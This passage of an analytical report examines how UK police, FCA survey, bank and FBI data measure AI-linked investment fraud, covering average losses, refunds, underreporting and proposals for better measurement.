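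Small groups also tend to have lower averages than large ones when a few huge losses pull up the mean, because most small groups don't include one. Northamptonshire Police recorded 353 investment fraud reports in 2025 with losses of more than £5.2 million, or about £14,700 each, which is far below the national £25,374. People in Northamptonshire may have less to invest, or the county may have had no very large losses that year. The AI reports, particularly the 193 from 2024/25, may also have included no very large losses. A single loss of £11.9 million would have exceeded the AI-linked losses of both years combined.

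The small number of reports also makes the rise from £6,200 to £10,000 uncertain. If one person in 2025/26 lost £1 million, the average for everyone else would be about £9,000. If three people did, the average for the rest would be about £6,900, and most of the rise would disappear.

The AI total appears to miss a lot when compared with other police figures. In 2024, victims lost more than £10 million to investment scams that used the identity of a famous person such as Martin Lewis, Elon Musk or the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, and the City of London Police said that AI-generated images and videos helped to promote them. The AI-linked total for 2024/25, a year that overlaps with 2024 by nine months, was only £1.2 million. Some of the celebrity scams will have used ordinary photographs, but AI probably played a part in more than an eighth of the losses. Many victims probably didn't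 mention AI, or the police didn't record it.

If the £10 million came from the 537 impersonation reports that the police counted in 2024, the average was at least £18,600. That is nearly twice the AI average for 2025/26, but below the £25,116 average for all investment fraud that year.

### Self-reported losses and refunds

All these totals depend on what victims tell the police. A person who paid £10,000 into a fake platform and saw the balance grow to £40,000 might report either amount as their loss. Victims who paid in cryptocurrency have to choose a valuation date, and some will add the fees they later paid to a recovery fraudster. The police releases don't describe any check against bank records.

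Simple mistakes can also affect a mean. If one victim in a thousand typed an extra zero, and their true losses were about average, the mean would be about £250 too high, while the median would hardly change.

The police figure probably counts what victims paid before any refunds. Many people report the fraud before their bank has decided on a refund, and the police don't mention refunds in their releases. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000, but payments to overseas accounts don't qualify. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade association for banks, puts refunds in the first year at 88% of eligible losses.

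If all the payments in the invented group of ten qualified for refunds, the nine people who lost £5,000 would get everything back. The tenth, who lost the most, would get £85,000 back and still be £151,880 worse off. The mean loss would fall from £28,188 to £15,188, and the median would be zero.

Real victims of investment fraud often do worse, because they send much of their money in ways the rules don't cover. In 2024, 66% of investment fraud reports involved cryptocurrency. A victim who moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then sends the coins to a criminal, generally can't claim under these rules. Even for bank-transfer fraud as a whole, banks refunded about 61% of losses in 2025, well below 88%. That share is based on the £354.3 million in refunds reported by UK Finance (2026) and the £576.4 million in losses reported by Which?.

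### Losses nobody reports

Kennedy and Mellor give an estimate of 4.1 million fraud incidents of all kinds in 2024, and police data showing £2.6 billion of losses in 2024/25, which includes only reported fraud. An American survey by AARP, an organisation for older people, found that of those who had money or sensitive information stolen and used fraudulently, only 21% reported it to their local police.

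Unreported fraud makes the police total too low, but it can make the average too high. A person who has lost their pension has more reason to file a report than someone who has lost £200. Suppose that in the group of ten, the person who lost £236,880 goes to the police, but only three of the nine who lost £5,000 do. The police would record a total of £251,880, which is less than the group lost, and an average of £62,970, which is more than twice the true average.

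Shame could have the opposite effect if people with very large losses are the least willing to tell anyone. There are no published figures on how reporting varies with the size of an investment fraud loss, so the direction of the error is uncertain. I would guess that small losses go unreported most often, because reporting them takes the same effort with less chance of a worthwhile result.

Losses also increased with age in the data from January 2023 to January 2024. The police said that people over 60 were the most likely to report investment fraud in 2025, partly because they tend to have larger savings or pensions. The FCA's survey found that under-35s were the most likely to say they had seen an AI-made promotion. A 25-year-old who loses money to one will probably lose much less than £28,188, although that may be all their savings.

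## How other measures of AI investment fraud compare

Police figures cover only victims who reported the fraud. Two other UK sources count investment fraud differently. One is a population survey, in which a sample of adults say whether they have experienced fraud. The other is bank data on payments customers made to criminals.

A survey can reach victims who told nobody, but not those who still believe their investment is real, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as a scam. Police reports describe individual cases in some detail, but many victims never file one. Banks know exactly how much money left an account, which is more reliable than a victim's memory, but they miss money that left by other routes and usually can't see the advert that started the fraud.

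| Source | What it counts | Period | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA's Financial Lives survey | UK adults who say they experienced an investment-related fraud or scam | 12 months before an interview in February to June 2024 | About 700,000 | No total |
| Police | Investment fraud reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2024 | 25,843 | £649.1m |
| Police | Same | 2025 | 34,673 | £879.8m |
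| UK Finance | Bank accounts from which customers paid an investment scam | 2024 | 11,809 | £158.1m |
| UK Finance | Same | 2025 | 14,893 | £221.5m |

### Victims in the FCA's survey

For its Financial Lives survey, the FCA questioned 17,950 adults and estimated that 1.2% of the population, or about 700,000 people, had experienced an investment-related fraud or scam in the previous year. The estimate includes cryptocurrency fraud and is presumably the source of the figure of 700,000 victims in the FCA's Waterloo station campaign.

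The 1.2% corresponds to about 215 respondents. Sampling error alone would put the true number between 550,000 and 750,000, but mistaken answers could matter more. People might wrongly report investment fraud in the past year because a genuine cryptocurrency collapsed or because the fraud happened two years earlier. If one in 200 people who hadn't experienced such fraud in the past year said they had, they would make up about 40% of the 700,000. The same error rate would barely affect the result for a question to which a third of people say yes.

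Many of the losses were small. Among victims who paid by a route other than their bank account, such as cryptocurrency, a credit card or cash, about half of those with a crypto fraud and 70% of those with another kind of investment fraud lost less than £300. The average loss in police reports is around £25,000. Multiplying that by 700,000 gives £17.5 billion, more than five times the £3.2 billion that victims reported losing to all fraud and cyber crime in 2025/26. The survey evidently includes many people with small losses who never went to the police.

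This may also explain why the sources differ on age. In the survey, about 2% of adults under 45 had experienced a pension or investment fraud, compared with about 1% of older adults. But the police found that over-60s were the most likely to report investment fraud in 2025. The police data for 2024 are closer to the survey. According to the City of London Police's *Over £649m lost to investment fraud in 2024* (2025), people aged 35 to 44 were more likely to be targets.

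Financial Lives doesn't report an average loss to compare with the £28,188. Respondents chose their loss from a list of ranges, and the FCA doesn't calculate means from ranges because it would have to guess where in each range the answers fall.

### Why the survey doesn't give a reporting rate

The 25,843 police reports from 2024 equal just under 4% of the survey's figure of 700,000 victims, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of victims who go to the police. The survey covers Scotland, which the police figures exclude, and more than half of its 12 months fell in 2023. Businesses can also file police reports, and one person can file more than one.

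Differences in definition could have a larger effect. A respondent whose coins disappeared from an online wallet might call it cryptocurrency fraud, while the police might record it as hacking. Someone who lost £40 on a worthless token might mention it in a survey but not think of it as a crime to report.

The FCA also asked victims whom they had told, and their answers suggest a much higher reporting rate. About 13% of crypto fraud victims and 10% of victims of other investment fraud said they had reported it to Action Fraud, again excluding people who paid from their bank account. If these shares applied to all 700,000, Action Fraud would have received between 70,000 and 91,000 reports, around three times as many as it did.

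Some respondents may have confused Action Fraud with their bank's fraud team, or the police may have filed their reports under another type of crime. The 700,000 figure could also be too high. Because the two groups contained only 95 and 86 people, sampling error alone could put each percentage off by six or seven points.

Neither 4% nor 13% is therefore a reliable basis for estimating the number of victims from police reports. Both are even less reliable for the 956 reports that mention AI, because victims who suspect AI was used may be more or less willing to report than others.

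### Investment scams in bank data

UK Finance recorded £221.5 million of losses to investment scams in 2025, the highest in a series that starts in 2020. Victims made nearly four payments per case and lost an average of about £14,900. These are losses before refunds, and victims got 48% of the money back.

For the same calendar year, the police recorded four times the losses that UK Finance did, and more than twice as many cases. The main reason is probably that UK Finance counts only bank transfers to criminals. Its investment scam figures leave out victims who paid by card. They may also leave out people who moved money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, because that transfer didn't go to a criminal. Cryptocurrency featured in 66% of the investment fraud reports to police in 2024. If it accounted for the same share of losses in 2025, the police figure without cryptocurrency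 would be about £300 million, not far above UK Finance's.

UK Finance's figures also depend on which firms send it data. The 35 firms on its list include Monzo and Starling but not Revolut, which has millions of UK customers. UK Finance counts only cases in which the bank has confirmed a loss, whereas the police accept the victim's own figure.

The two sources show fairly similar growth in 2025. Cases rose by 26% in the bank data and 31% in the police data, while losses rose by 40% and 36% respectively. The banks' figures don't depend on the police reporting system, so they are good evidence that the increase in investment fraud reports wasn't just caused by the move to Report Fraud.

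This agreement is recent, though. In 2024, cases in the bank data rose by 15% while police reports fell by 7%. UK Finance also warns that victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 probably began earlier.

The FCA's Financial Lives survey and the bank data differ by much more. About 0.5% of adults surveyed, equivalent to some 270,000 people, said they had paid an investment or crypto scam from their bank account. That is roughly 25 times the number of cases UK Finance recorded at around that time.

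Victims' failure to report scams can't explain a gap of this kind. Across all types of scam, about 2 million adults told the FCA they had authorised a payment from their bank account that turned out to be a scam, and 65% said they had reported it to their account provider. That would be 1.3 million people, but UK Finance counted only 231,474 cases in 2024. Many respondents may have meant debit card payments, which UK Finance doesn't count as transfers. Others may have reported losses that their bank never confirmed as fraud.

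UK Finance publishes no figures on AI. It has data on whether scams began online, by telephone or by email, but these are based on what victims report. Banks couldn't establish the origin of cases that make up 24% of losses, and in those cases they are unlikely to know whether AI generated the advert.

### AI's share in the FBI's figures

The largest count of fraud reports that mention AI comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in the United States. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million.

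| Measure | AI-related | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IC3 complaints, 2025 | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| All IC3 losses, 2025 | $893m | $20.9bn | 4.3% |
| IC3 investment complaints, 2025 | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% |
| IC3 investment losses, 2025 | $632m | $8.65bn | 7.3% |
| All losses reported to Report Fraud, 2025/26 | £9.6m | £3.2bn | 0.3% |
| UK investment fraud reports | At most 956 (2025/26) | 34,673 (2025) | At most 2.8% |
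| UK investment fraud losses | At most £9.6m (2025/26) | £879.8m (2025) | At most 1.1% |

AI's share of all reported losses is about 14 times higher in the American data. Differences in how the two bodies record AI probably account for much of the gap. Criminals seem unlikely to use AI 14 times as much against Americans, since they advertise on the same platforms in both countries and can run the same deepfake with a different celebrity.

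Average losses also contribute to the difference between the American and UK figures. In the UK, reports that mention AI have a much lower average loss than investment fraud reports in general. In the US, investment complaints that mention AI involved an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for other investment complaints. The American data therefore don't support the idea that AI scams take less from each victim.

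The FBI figures can also be used to estimate how many of the 956 UK reports concern investment fraud. Investment is the largest category of AI-related complaint in the US as well, but it accounts for only 19% of all such complaints, or 32% of the 13,496 in the listed categories. At these rates, between about 190 and 310 of the UK reports would be about investment fraud, though the mix of crimes may well differ between the countries.

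### How each body decides that AI was involved

The FBI applies its AI label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels. A complaint about a supposed AI trading bot would qualify and, on a literal reading, so would one from a victim who mentioned asking a chatbot whether the investment was genuine. The FBI's definition doesn't require anyone to confirm that criminals used AI, although iTnews described the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted losses.

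Report Fraud counts reports in which victims "identified AI as a factor". This sounds narrower than the FBI's definition, because a victim could mention AI in passing without identifying it as a factor in the fraud. If police analysts applied the Report Fraud definition strictly, that could explain some of the difference between the countries.

Financial Lives provides a third measure. The FCA asked victims how they had first heard about the scam and included "AI-generated scam adverts or promotions" as a possible answer. Victims chose it in 2% of 881 cases, which covered all kinds of bank-transfer scam as well as investment and pension fraud. Respondents could pick several answers, but someone who saw a deepfake on Facebook might have ticked only "advert on social media".

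All of these measures miss AI that victims don't notice. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. A victim may remember a strange video but is unlikely to recognise that a program wrote the friendly messages that followed.

Because victims can also suspect AI wrongly, the 6% of American investment complaints that refer to AI could reflect very different amounts of AI use. Suppose criminals used AI in 40% of the frauds. If 14% of those victims mentioned AI in their complaints and 0.7% of the other victims mentioned it wrongly, 6% of all complaints would refer to AI. The share would also be 6% if criminals used AI in only 3% of the frauds, 60% of those victims mentioned it, and just over 4% of the others mentioned it wrongly. These rates are invented, but nothing the FBI published rules out either case.

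Age may affect whether victims mention AI. In the FBI data, 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over refer to AI, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints. This fits the FCA's finding that younger adults are more likely to believe they have seen AI-made promotions, although the types of crime also vary with age.

The FBI didn't record the AI label before 2025, so its figures can't show whether the UK's fivefold rise had an American counterpart.

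### The National Assessment Centre's judgement

The National Assessment Centre wrote its fraud assessment to inform the government's 2026 Fraud Strategy. Its analysts relied on public sources and their own intelligence, so they could use evidence that victims never see, such as what criminals sell each other online.

They judged it "almost certain" that criminals will increasingly use generative AI for fraud, including deepfakes, voice cloning and the language models behind chatbots. They also judged it "highly likely" that generative AI affects fraud more than any other form of AI does. British intelligence analysts normally use "almost certain" for a probability of at least 95% and "highly likely" for 80% to 90%.

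These probabilities measure how sure the analysts are, not how much fraud involves AI. An analyst could be 95% sure that criminals will use more AI even if AI played a part in only 2% of frauds today. Generative AI could also matter more than every other form of AI and still be absent from most scams.

The National Assessment Centre was more specific about phishing, the fake emails and texts that criminals use to obtain passwords and bank details. It judged that language models, used alongside ready-made phishing kits, are highly likely to be helping to significantly increase the volume and sophistication of phishing. Victims are least likely to notice AI when it is used to write text. The assessment is therefore a good reason to think that counts of reports mentioning AI miss much of its use, though it doesn't estimate how much.

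### What a sound measure would need

Report Fraud could add a fixed question to its form asking every fraud victim whether they think criminals used AI to make a video, voice, picture or message, with "don't know" as an option. A follow-up could ask why they think so, to distinguish victims who had read a warning about that exact video from those who thought the presenter looked odd. The form would need a separate box for products that merely claim to trade with AI. The new question would probably make the first year's total jump, so growth would be meaningful only from the second year.

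Such a question would record only what victims believe, so specialists would also have to examine the adverts, recordings and messages from a random sample of investment fraud reports each year. If they examined 400 reports and found AI in 20% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Comparing their findings with the victims' answers would show how often victims miss AI and how often they wrongly suspect it.

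The result would probably be an undercount, because many adverts disappear before anyone saves a copy and it is hard to prove that AI wrote a text. Platforms could help by supplying the adverts that victims describe. One major platform has already worked with UK Finance to test whether shared intelligence could improve the screening of adverts, and detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30%.

Surveys can show a trend only if they keep the same wording from one edition to the next. Before 2024, the FCA's Financial Lives survey asked about unsolicited approaches that could be investment or pension scams. It then began asking about actual frauds, which is a better question, but the answers can't be compared with those from 2022 to show whether investment fraud had risen. The 33% figure for believed exposure can become part of a trend only if the FCA repeats the question with the same kind of sample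 and treats "don't know" answers the same way.

The FCA could add that question to Financial Lives, so that the same people were asked what they had seen and whether they had lost money. The survey would still include too few victims of AI-made adverts to learn much about them. At the rates found in 2024, only about five of its 18,000 respondents would be investment fraud victims who said the scam started with such an advert.
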